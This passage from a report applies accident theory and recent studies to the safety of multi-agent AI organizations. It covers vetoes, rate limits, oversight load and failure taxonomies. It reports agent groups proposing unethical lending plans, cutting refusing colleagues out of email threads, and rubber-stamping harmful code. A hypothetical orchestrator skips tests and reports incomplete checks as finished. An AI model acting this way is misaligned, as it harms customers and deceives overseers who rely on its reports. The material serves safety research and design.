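For a decentralized group, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With five agents who all read one another, βρ would be 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. Because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, no amount of self-correction would stop the early spread. A builder would have to remove some channels or check messages before agents read them. Xie and colleagues tried the second approach with a filter that traced each claim's source. The filter prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs.

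Giving agents a second route to the evidence can also help. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found that flat teams coped better with lost or faulty messages than hierarchical or sequential ones, as long as the extra route still carried the evidence. In the payment service, the reviewer could read the bank's error logs directly instead of relying on the orchestrator's summary.

A single planner can also coordinate only a limited number of tasks. In *OrchBench* (2026), a simulation of orchestrators' plans with up to 100 agents, Claude Opus 4.8 arranged 98.1% of the necessary transfers of information between tasks when there were 500 tasks, but only 44.1% when there were 1,000.

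### Placing an agent organization on Perrow's chart

Perrow placed whole industries on his chart, but a builder should place each activity separately, because the same agent organization may write code slowly and charge cards instantly.

An activity is too tightly coupled for intervention to work if a wrong action does irreversible harm before the organization can notice and stop it. By this test, a duplicate charge is tightly coupled, while a bad code change that waits overnight for release is loosely coupled.

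A builder can also delay one step on purpose and measure how much later the whole task finishes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) did this with one-second delays. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, delaying a message between them lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system of agents that builds software in several phases, the same kind of delay added 59 seconds on average, but the median was 6.6 seconds. A few long runs therefore account for much of the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Anyone who copies the test should repeat it many times with and without the delay.

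A builder can test for complexity by planting a known error and seeing where it surfaces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its visible symptom in 95 failed runs. Errors that surface that far from their source are hard to diagnose by looking at the agent that seems to have failed. The builder should also list what the agents share, such as a model, a database or a set of instructions, because Perrow counts components that several others depend on as a sign of complexity.

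Feedback loops are another of his signs, but removing them from an agent organization may be a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which structures with feedback neutralized more than 40% of the faults that caused a linear pipeline to fail. A loop that returns bad work to its author adds an interaction, but one the designer planned and can follow.

### How much happens before anyone can intervene

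The number of actions an organization takes before somebody stops it is the number of agents, times the rate at which each one acts, times the response time. For example, 50 agents that each act every 2 seconds take 25 actions a second in total.

| Who responds | Response time | Actions that pass first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor agent | 20 seconds | 500 |
| Human | 10 minutes | 15,000 |
| Human, with each agent limited to one irreversible action a minute | 10 minutes | 500 irreversible |

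The limit reduces the human's exposure as much as replacing her with the supervisor agent would. The agents can keep working at full speed on reversible actions, which someone can undo later. The human also doesn't share the agents' model, so she may notice an error that a supervisor agent running on that model would miss.

These numbers hold only if the supervisor learns of the problem immediately and one message stops every agent. Approving each action beforehand is much harder. If 25 requests arrive each second and each takes 20 seconds to answer, a supervisor agent would have to consider 500 requests at once to keep its backlog from growing indefinitely. Even with the limit, a human would receive 50 requests a minute. The research review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) warns that people who oversee many agents become overloaded and may approve recommendations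 without checking them. Prior approval is therefore realistic only for a small class of actions, such as releases to the live service.

When each agent has its own limit, the total number of irreversible actions allowed also grows with the organization. If the builder expands from 50 agents to 500, the human could face 5,000 irreversible actions instead of 500, even if every agent stays within its limit. A single cap for the whole organization avoids this.

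### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost over $460 million in 2012 through about 45 minutes of unintended automated trading. The company used ordinary software rather than AI agents, but it had the same difficulty with speed. The following account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

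Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the counter this function used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code that reused the old function's activation flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

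On August 1, the eighth server received orders with the flag, ran the old function and kept sending orders because the counter was gone. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. At that rate, about 30,000 trades would have gone through while a supervisor took 20 seconds to answer, and nearly 900,000 if the answer took ten minutes.

Knight's staff had information about the error, but nothing stopped the orders automatically. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account whose $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them. Another part of the firm did have automatic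 shutdowns for some of its trading strategies.

The staff then tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran the old function too, and the losses grew.

Both sides of the older debate can cite this accident as evidence. The reused flag, the missing counter and the neglected server combined in a way that nobody foresaw, as normal accident theory predicts. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it, and Perrow himself regards accidents caused by large management failures as avoidable.

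The failed repair matters most for choosing how much authority to centralize. The staff's local discretion did harm because they used it while the system was running. A central halt would have worked before anyone understood the fault, and the staff could then have investigated without trades piling up. Obedience and discretion conflict less when staff obey the halt first and use their discretion afterward. This sequence works only where stopping is safe. A payment service that stops taking cards loses sales but can usually recover. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its operators can't simply wait. Who should decide what happens after the halt is a separate question of decision migration.

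### Loosening the coupling

A queue puts time between an agent's decision and its effect. If every release waits thirty minutes, another agent or a human has thirty minutes to withdraw it. Others must be able to inspect and empty the queue, or the delay only postpones the harm. Waiting actions can also go out of date, so the deployment agent should recheck each one before carrying it out.

A shared store of messages can play a similar role between agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish their findings to a common datastore without waiting for one another. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4%, and adding an eighth that failed at every step didn't change the score. But the failing agent published nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how the group would have handled false information.

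Rate limits reduce the damage per minute, but they can also slow the repair. If a cap of 50 irreversible actions a minute applies to refunds as well as charges, reversing 15,000 duplicate charges takes five hours. Refunds need a separate limit that is high enough for emergencies.

In a staged release, a change reaches a small share of the work first. The payment service might send 1% of its charges through new code and watch for errors before going further. Each stage has to last longer than the slowest interaction that could go wrong. In the earlier example, the duplicate charge appeared only after a ten-minute retry, so a five-minute stage would have missed it. Knight copied its new code to the servers over several days, but the trading program that used the code didn't begin until August 1, so the early stages didn't reveal the missing copy.

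Making an action reversible gives a slow supervisor more time. A payment service can often reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If it waits an hour before collecting, a human who responds in ten minutes can cancel a duplicate charge before the customer pays it. Shops get their money later as a result, and some will object.

Narrower permissions mainly reduce complexity, because fewer agents can affect the same component. If the third coding agent had not been allowed to mute alerts, the duplicate charge would at least have triggered one. But agents with narrower permissions must ask for help more often, and an agent that sees a problem may be unable to fix it.

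Perrow's warning that safety devices add complexity applies to most of these methods. A queue can jam, and a rate limit can block an urgent repair. Removing a permission that no agent needs adds no new part that can fail, so a builder can reasonably do that first and then cap the irreversible actions that remain.

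## Settling conflicts between safety and the organization's other goals

Limits on speed and permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine what it should do when the safe action takes more time or money. A builder should settle such conflicts before they arise by stating which goal takes priority, including every safety constraint unchanged in each part of a divided task, and giving an independent checker the power to block a release, not just object to it. Well-behaved agents aren't enough, because a group can neglect a goal that each member would have respected when working alone.

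### Competing goals in human organizations

High-reliability theory assumes that an organization's leaders put safety first and that its members share that goal. Weick's idea that culture can replace orders depends on this assumption.

Perrow and Sagan objected that real organizations pursue several goals at once. Owners want output, departments try to protect their budgets and reputations, and managers want to meet the deadlines they have promised. Any of these goals can outweigh safety, even when everyone believes that safety comes first.

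Production pressure often works by reversing the burden of proof, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Space shuttle engineers originally had to show that a flight was safe before it could go ahead. By the night before Challenger's last launch in 1986, after repeated delays and several flights that had survived damage to the seals in their booster rockets, those who urged caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching because they feared the seals could fail in the cold. NASA overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

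Boeing's 737 MAX is a slower example. To compete with Airbus, Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. It then gave a flight-control program more authority over the aircraft while letting the program rely on a single sensor. Some engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration raised concerns about the certification, and their managers overruled them. Two of the aircraft crashed. Barkett and colleagues point out that in each of their cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled in accordance with procedure. An agent organization could likewise have a good channel for objections and still ignore them.

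Barkett and colleagues chose their cases from famous disasters, so the cases show how production pressure causes accidents but not how often. The Berkeley team had the opposite problem because it studied only successes.

Defenders of high-reliability theory have a partial answer. La Porte and Rochlin told Perrow that the Berkeley work only describes how some organizations succeed. If so, the researchers need only claim that they found a shared priority for safety at a few sites, not that most organizations have one. Defenders can add that safety and the organization's other goals often coincide at such sites, since a carrier that keeps losing aircraft can't carry out its mission. The Berkeley team also noticed conflicts between these goals, such as when the Navy shortened a carrier's preparation to save money.

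But if this answer is right, the practices may work only where people already share the priority because somebody has settled the conflict. The carrier example is little help in settling it, because in peacetime a captain could cancel flights without losing much.

### How agents without careers come into conflict

This objection still applies to AI agents, even though they have no jobs to lose or departments to defend, because their instructions, scores and trained habits can conflict. A score affects an agent's behavior if the builder trains the agent on it, uses it to choose between role specifications, or states it in the instructions.

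Suppose the payment service's orchestrator is scored on the number of requests finished each day, and its reviewer on the number of defects found. The orchestrator scores higher if it skips a slow test or reports an incomplete check as finished. The reviewer scores higher if it reports forty trivial style faults, and it gains nothing by helping a coding agent avoid a serious fault. Both scores can rise while more customers pay twice, because neither counts duplicate charges.

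Even when their scores don't conflict, agents can neglect a goal because they were never told about it. Suppose a request says to reduce the load on a slow bank and never to charge a customer twice. The orchestrator gives one agent the retry delay, another the storage of payment records and a third the alerts. If it mentions duplicate charges only to the first agent, the second has no reason to consider them when it deletes records sooner.

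The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that no member has.

### The Anthropic comparison

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and elsewhere. They gave 12 tasks to organizations of agents and to single agents running on the same model, at first Claude Opus 4.1. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

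The researchers gave ten tasks to a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had punished, such as discriminatory lending. For comparison, a single agent received a list of roles and simulated the discussion by itself. Seven language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude.

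The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work and coding agents approved one another's changes. One was to build a news recommender that attracted many views without spreading misinformation. The other was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. The researchers could measure the results directly by counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases.

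On average, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a bank that wanted larger profits from its loans. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them automatic refinancing, with a compliance plan to limit scrutiny from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

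Refusals explain only part of the difference. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. But leaving refusals out reduced the single agents' advantage in the consultancy only from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the graders' original seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also judged the organizations' proposals less ethical (0.38 against 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1). This check is limited, since the raters were crowdworkers and only one read each of the 74 proposals.

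### What happened to the concerns

Some of the consultancy's agents raised ethical concerns by email. Others, working on narrow jobs such as financial projections, ignored those emails or left the senders out of later ones. When an agent refused to take part, the rest stopped writing to it and sent their contributions to agents that were still working. This made the agent that assembled the proposal less likely to refuse.

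A simpler explanation than retaliation is that an agent trying to finish a subtask writes to whoever can help, and a colleague who has refused can't. The agents had nothing to gain by retaliating, though the same behavior would look like retaliation in a human office. Shen and colleagues also suspect that training agents to be helpful plays a part. Agents tended to keep a colleague's unethical suggestion and add a caveat rather than reject it, so the final proposal contained both the harmful plan and language that protected the client from blame.

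The software team produced a harmful result without anyone overruling a concern. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that described the goal as minimizing misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither could see the other's work. The team's recommender had 88% misinformation among its top fifty articles and 4.1 million views, while a single agent's recommender had 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views.

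Approval by a second agent didn't reliably catch such conflicts. In another run, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised an evaluation method that maximized it. It asked the ranking agent to approve the plan. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the plan without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and didn't compare a change with their own work.

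Rearranging the consultancy had only a small effect. The researchers sampled 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents, which were hierarchical, flat, arranged around a hub or connected at random. They also varied the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics, which had a clear effect. They did not vary whether any agent had formal authority to block a proposal, so the results don't show that such a veto would be useless.

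### Where the gap closed

The ethics gap depended heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, and estimated how much better or worse an organization did than a single agent.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
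| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | no significant change | −0.142 | no significant change |

In two settings, the newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the ethics gap between organizations and single agents, but it also removed most of the organizations' business advantage. Builders therefore have less to fear from using an organization in those settings, but also less to gain. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organizations more ethical by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Even in the consultancy, the averages hide a few runs with very low ethics scores, in tasks about a car plant and an election. Those runs matter more than the average to someone worried about rare accidents.

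The researchers suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra safety training for agent tasks, since the company had tested it specifically for safety in email tasks. Later models may behave differently again.

The gap was largely absent for two OpenAI models, but the reasons aren't reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse than single agents at business. A small gap between a group and its members can therefore mean that both are safe, that both are unsafe, or that the group doesn't function properly.

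These tasks also differ somewhat from accident prevention. The researchers designed the software tasks so that no solution could fully meet both goals, forcing a choice that ordinary work may seldom require. The consultancy tasks tested willingness to recommend harmful business practices, and only the sepsis task resembles the operation of a dangerous system. The study is good evidence that builders must test the whole organization, but weaker evidence of how often a group of coding agents would let a dangerous release through.

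Shen and colleagues also don't establish a remedy, and they leave monitor agents and organization-wide rules to future work. Peer approval in the software team didn't prevent the gap, but the peers weren't specifically told to look for conflicts between goals.

### A deadline and a failing test

A single case with illustrative numbers makes a builder's choices easier to compare. At 6 p.m. a bank will switch off the connection that the payment service uses to charge the bank's customers. A new release uses the replacement connection. At 5:15 p.m. the reviewer finds in testing that 3 of 1,000 simulated charges went through twice, always after an automatic retry. A proper fix will take until 8 p.m., and the bank's customers make 1,200 charges an hour.

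| Action at 6 p.m. | Charges blocked or left uncertain by 8 p.m. | Expected duplicate charges |
|---|---|---|
| Release on time | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for the fix | 2,400 blocked | 0 |
| Release with automatic retries off | 24 to check by hand | 0 |

The last row assumes that 1% of the bank's confirmations go missing. Without retries, each of those charges stays unresolved until someone asks the bank whether it went through.

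An orchestrator scored on throughput would weigh 7 expected duplicate charges against 2,400 blocked ones and release on time. Duplicates can be refunded, so this isn't unreasonable, but the figure of 7 assumes that the bank loses confirmations at the same rate as in the test. If the switch to the new connection raised that rate from 1% to 30%, the expected number of duplicates would rise to 216. Automatic retries may therefore do the most harm just after the deadline.

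Turning retries off avoids most of the conflict, and a short test could confirm before 6 p.m. that it works. But somebody has to look for such an option, and the orchestrator's score gives it no reason to look. A reviewer scored on defects has done its job once it reports the failure.

### Ranking the goals

The simplest way to settle the conflict is to rank the goals in every role specification. For example, avoiding duplicate charges could rank first, keeping the service available second, and meeting deadlines third. The orchestrator would then have to delay or change the release. A ranking can also restore the burden of proof that applied before Challenger, if it requires agents to treat an unexplained test failure as unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

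Ranking safety strictly above every other goal would block every release, because any release has some chance of causing a duplicate charge. Even a test of 1,000 charges with no duplicates can't rule out a true rate of 3 in 1,000. The builder therefore has to set a threshold, such as holding any release that produces a duplicate in the standard test. Setting it means deciding how much risk to accept, which is better done before a deadline is close.

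Ranking the goals also doesn't help if an agent doesn't notice that two of them conflict. In the software tasks, Shen and colleagues told the agents about both goals, but the agents could discover the trade-off only by doing the work. The news recommender was supposed to keep misinformation to 5% of the top fifty articles, but even the single agent that deliberately penalized misinformation ended at 20%.

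### Carrying constraints through a divided task

To keep a constraint from disappearing, the builder can attach it to every subtask. Ordinary software should copy it word for word from the original request, because an orchestrator may weaken it when summarizing. The news team, though small, loosened its limit on misinformation from less than 5% in the brief to less than 20% in its documentation.

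Giving each agent a copy of a constraint is not enough when the constraint concerns how several parts fit together. The agent in charge of record storage can't work out from "Never charge a customer twice" how long to keep records. To prevent double charges, the system must keep records longer than the longest retry delay, and neither the storage agent nor the retry agent can check this from its own part. Someone must be responsible for a test that runs both agents' changes together for longer than that delay.

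Copying a numerical limit to every agent can also fail. If a service must answer within 300 milliseconds and the orchestrator gives that same limit to three agents whose programs run one after another, each program can meet it while the customer waits 900 milliseconds. The orchestrator has to divide the limit, for example into 100 milliseconds each, and then test the total. Long lists of copied constraints also make it harder for an agent to attend to each one, so a builder should copy only those that guard against losses the organization can't accept.

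### A separate budget for safety work

An orchestrator under pressure can save time by cutting tests, so a builder can reserve resources for testing that the orchestrator can't use for anything else. For instance, the reviewer might get a fifth of the computing allowed for each release. In the payment example, this reserve would cover another test with retries turned off. If the reviewer had already used it up on routine checks, nobody could test the best option before 6 p.m., so part of the reserve should be kept for surprises.

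The reserve can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. An agent can use it all on easy tests that always pass, so that meeting the quota looks like evidence of safety. After several months without an incident, the owner may decide that the reserve is wasteful. Barkett and colleagues describe this false assurance from past success at NASA. Site reliability engineering has a related device, the error budget, which stops risky changes once failures exceed an agreed amount.

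### A veto that software enforces

In the consultancy, an agent with a concern could only send an email, and the other agents could stop reading its emails. A veto takes effect even if the others ignore the concern. The deployment tool can refuse any release that lacks the reviewer's approval of that exact version, whatever the orchestrator has concluded about the deadline.

Someone still needs the power to overrule a mistaken veto. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. They also recommend that this chain have no control over the safety function's authority to delay a release. In the payment service, the orchestrator should therefore not be able to overrule the reviewer. The on-call engineer can have that power, and the tool should send her the original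 test results because an orchestrator's summary might leave out an important fact.

A written answer can become an empty formality, like the caveats the consultancy's agents gave in response to ethical concerns, so the release should stay blocked until the engineer accepts the answer. The veto is also less effective if the reviewer uses it for trivial faults, because an engineer who has overruled thirty complaints about variable names may overrule the next complaint without reading it. Restricting the veto to a short list of serious harms makes this less likely, but it can let through harms that nobody listed.

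### Opposed roles

A more ambitious design gives agents a common goal but opposing incentives. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe such a system at their company, Isotopes AI, where more than fifty specialized agents analyze financial data. Planners push for completeness, executors for a practical result and critics for correctness. A planner states the acceptance criteria before work begins, and a human approves them. Any critic can then reject output in its own field, and a majority can't overrule it. Repeated failures, policy breaches and irreconcilable disagreements between critics go to a human.

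In one task the agents had to match nine invoices with a company's expense records. The critics caught missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts, and sent the work back until the agents had extracted them. The system matched eight invoices and correctly identified the ninth as awaiting payment.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that, across 522 sessions with real users, the system caught more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, with 38.6% overhead. These are a company's figures for its own product, and the accuracy of the interception rate depends on how well missed errors were counted. The figures also don't show how much of the benefit came from opposed incentives, since the system had more checking, different models and human approval as well.

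There is some evidence that opposition by itself doesn't help. Among Shen and colleagues' 90 organizations, those with the best combinations of business and ethics scores were often made up entirely of agents told to ignore ethics or entirely of agents without that instruction. Mixed organizations were less often among the best. But agents in the mixed organizations could only argue by email, whereas a critic at Isotopes AI can stop the work. The two findings are compatible if disagreement helps mainly when someone has the authority to act on it.

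Opposition between agents can also be superficial. A LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, describes agents so alike that if one took a bad action, the rest would too. To avoid this, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run writers and critics on models from different companies. A coding agent may also take less care because it expects the critic to catch its mistakes.

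A less obvious weakness is that the team can revise and resubmit work the critic rejects. Suppose the critic misses a certain fault 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the team never fixes it. The fault then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five attempts. In the Isotopes AI design, managers see the approved result but not the retry history, so work that failed four times looks the same as work that passed on the first attempt. In the payment service, the tool could allow only two attempts, which would cut the chance to 19%, and then send the on-call engineer every rejected version with the reasons for rejection.

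## Writing the practices into agent roles

A veto lets the reviewer stop a bad release, but the reviewer must first notice that it is bad. In high-reliability theory, this noticing comes from organizational mindfulness. Nobody can specify mindfulness completely in advance, because it includes attention to unexpected events. But a builder can specify when an agent must look for trouble, what evidence it must produce and what it may do next. No study appears to have tested such a specification as a whole, but the evidence on its parts favors it over a general instruction to be careful.

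### Four levers

A builder can shape an agent's behavior through its instructions, its permissions and tools, the fixed code that runs the workflow, and the rewards used to train the model.

Instruction text is the easiest of these to add, and it can cover matters of judgment that no program could check. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) quotes role prompts from a research system. One directs the lead agent to coordinate and leave the research to others, and another forbids a subagent to repeat a query with the same tool. However, nothing enforces instruction text. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a role prompt as clauses "with nothing to make them bind". In older research on software agents, designers could make a rule impossible to break, or punish an agent that broke one.

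Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of role prompts. They gave competition mathematics problems to teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model. Some teams had a prompt for each role, while in others all three agents received the same generic prompt. The role prompts greatly changed the agents' behavior. With the generic prompt, all three agents wrote their own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% with role prompts. But the role prompts didn't make the team's first answer more accurate with any of the three models tested.

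Permissions and tools can make an action impossible but can't make an agent notice anything. In a stricter version of the experiment, the planner's message format had no field for a final answer, and the planner never gave one. But it could still solve the whole problem, so a model that judged a sample of first rounds found no real division of labor in 7% to 19% of them. Between 8% and 17% of runs also never finished, because an agent kept producing messages that the strict format rejected.

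Workflow code runs a step at a set point whether or not an agent initiates it. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), for example, describes a coding system that validates work at each phase, outside the agents' prompts. Such code guarantees that a check runs, but not that the check is good, and it covers only the steps someone anticipated.

The workflow also determines when agents learn that they are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' teams, an answer went to an outside evaluator only if the reviewer approved it, and reviewers with a role prompt often withheld approval. With the model gemma-4, teams with role prompts recovered from a wrong first answer 22% of the time, compared with 61% for teams without them. The researchers then left the role prompts unchanged but had the code submit an answer in every round. On a subset of the problems, recovery rose from 20% to 61%. This was a single exploratory run,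 and the evaluator had the correct answers, which is rare outside a benchmark. The result still suggests that the payment service's reviewer should be able to block a release without blocking the tests that would show what is wrong with it.

Training rewards can build habits that apply in situations nobody listed. But training reinforces only what somebody scores, and Dietterich notes that the most dangerous failure modes are too rare for anyone to learn to handle from experience. A builder who rents a model usually can't retrain it and has to work with its existing habits, including some that override its instructions.

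### Two published mappings

Two papers translate the five principles into features of an agent system.

| Principle | Xian and colleagues | *The Six Sigma Agent* |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Give the highest reward when the whole program runs, and little or none for single steps | Assume that errors will occur and design for detection and recovery |
| Reluctance to simplify | Run code before committing a change | Break tasks into small parts to expose possible failures |
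| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents examine critical code, for example by debate | Keep a shared record of finished tasks |
| Commitment to resilience | Add an agent that finds and fixes bugs | Add more agents when a vote is contested |
| Deference to expertise | Let subagents disobey the head agent through negotiation | Take a consensus of the agents' answers |

Xian and colleagues did not test their changes. Their version of reluctance to simplify requires an agent to run its code, which keeps part of the practice because the agent can't just assume the code works. However, the three payment changes that together caused a double charge each ran without problems, so running them separately would have confirmed the simple view that they were harmless. The practice also depends on people who see the same event differently. A debate between agents could supply those different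 views, but Xian and colleagues list debate under sensitivity to operations, where it fits badly because agents can argue about code for hours without looking at the live system.

The reward for a working program is called preoccupation with failure, but it captures little of that practice. It does withhold credit for plausible steps toward a program that doesn't run. But an agent that makes three dangerous mistakes and recovers by luck gets the same reward as an agent that makes none, so the reward doesn't reflect the near-misses that the practice is meant to use. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xian and colleagues suggest staggering rewards through a task, which would preserve more of this information. Rewarding agents for reporting mistakes would come even closer to the practice.

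A bug-fixing agent is useful, but resilience also concerns the errors it misses. The right to disobey is the most faithful of the five. It applies especially when a task is unsafe or the subagent lacks the tools to do it properly. It resembles stop authority, except that the subagent has to negotiate first, unlike a sailor on a flight deck. The head agent still decides what happens next and can give the refused task to a more compliant subagent, so this isn't decision migration.

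*The Six Sigma Agent* describes a system that splits a task into the smallest parts it can check, has several models do each part and takes the majority answer. Presenting this as reluctance to simplify nearly reverses the principle. No single part of the payment service contains the double charge, so agents could vote unanimously and correctly that every part is fine. The shared record also passes each winning answer to later tasks as a verified fact, although what the agents concluded may differ from what the bank did.

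A group of agents that treats consensus as deference to expertise can overrule the one member who knows better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents critiqued one another and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

The paper's best-known figure, 3.4 errors per million actions, also depends on the agents' errors being independent. An appendix explains that the figure comes from a formula for thirteen agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. (Worked through, the formula gives about one per million.) The paper estimates the correlation between errors of different model families at 0.08, and its own correction for correlated errors then gives

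0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004,

or about 4,000 errors per million. That is still much better than the 50,000 expected from one agent, but more than a thousand times worse than the headline figure.

The system comes closer to deferring to expertise when the vote is split. In one case, five agents split three to two on the severity of a reported security flaw. Four more agents settled the vote, but the disagreement still prompted a human security review. A split vote can indicate that an expert is needed, even if it can't identify one.

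### How multi-agent systems fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in practice. Six experts read 150 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into fourteen types. A language model then used those types to label failures in 1,642 runs from seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
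| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%); losing earlier conversation (2.8%); disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
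| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The fourteen figures add up to about 100%, so they are shares of the recorded failures, not the chance that a run will fail in a given way. They also depend on the mix of systems studied. More than a third of the runs came from one framework, AG2, solving mathematics and quiz questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote different shares based on only about 200 runs. A builder can use the list of failure types as a checklist, but the percentages are not a reliable forecast for a new system.

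Only 1.5% of the failures came from agents disobeying their roles. More forceful wording about who does what would therefore directly prevent few failures, though clearer instructions might also reduce other kinds, such as stopping too early.

The verification failures are more worrying for anyone relying on a reviewer. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did only superficial work, such as confirming that code compiled, although their prompts told them to be thorough. In one case, a reviewer passed a chess program without testing it against the rules of chess. Faulty checks were also common when the task succeeded. In a small sample from ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones were labelled as having incorrect checks. A builder who investigates only failed runs would overlook many of these near-misses.

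### How far better role text helps

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role prompts so that only senior agents could end a discussion and reviewers looked for unusual cases specific to the task. The number of programming tasks completed successfully rose from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). They then changed the workflow so that it continued until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been addressed, up to a maximum number of rounds. Successes rose to 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, an easier coding benchmark, neither change added more than two percentage points.

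The better ChatDev prompts worked partly by strengthening rank, which is the opposite of deference to expertise. But the fault they addressed was that a junior agent ended discussions before anyone had dealt with the requirements. The two approaches are compatible if only senior agents can close a discussion but any agent can raise a problem.

In AG2, improving the prompt worked at least as well as changing the structure. Adding a verification section to the prompt raised accuracy on 200 mathematics problems by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy by about as much with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4 the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't support a general rule that structure matters more than wording.

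A comparison of two whole systems suggests that prompt text and workflow reduce different kinds of failure. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, writes standard operating procedures into its agents' prompts, while ChatDev has separate testing and review phases. On the same tasks and model, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the procedures kept agents to their tasks and that the review phases caught more mistakes. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

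Cemri and colleagues cite high-reliability research as showing that good design principles can prevent organizational failures, but the research established less than that. Their own repairs to two agent systems are better evidence for the value of design, though both systems still failed many tasks.

Later work has mostly found modest or mixed gains from better roles:

- *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found that the only multi-agent workflow with a positive overall gain, of 3.05 points, was one that searched through different agent prompts. The study didn't isolate the prompts as the cause.
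- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that richer communication protocols cut communication failures by up to 15 percentage points, while better prompts did not eliminate them. It warns against treating such repairs as recipes for other systems.
- *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that agents in simulated companies did much better at their individual roles than at whole tasks, which often failed when one agent passed incomplete work to another.

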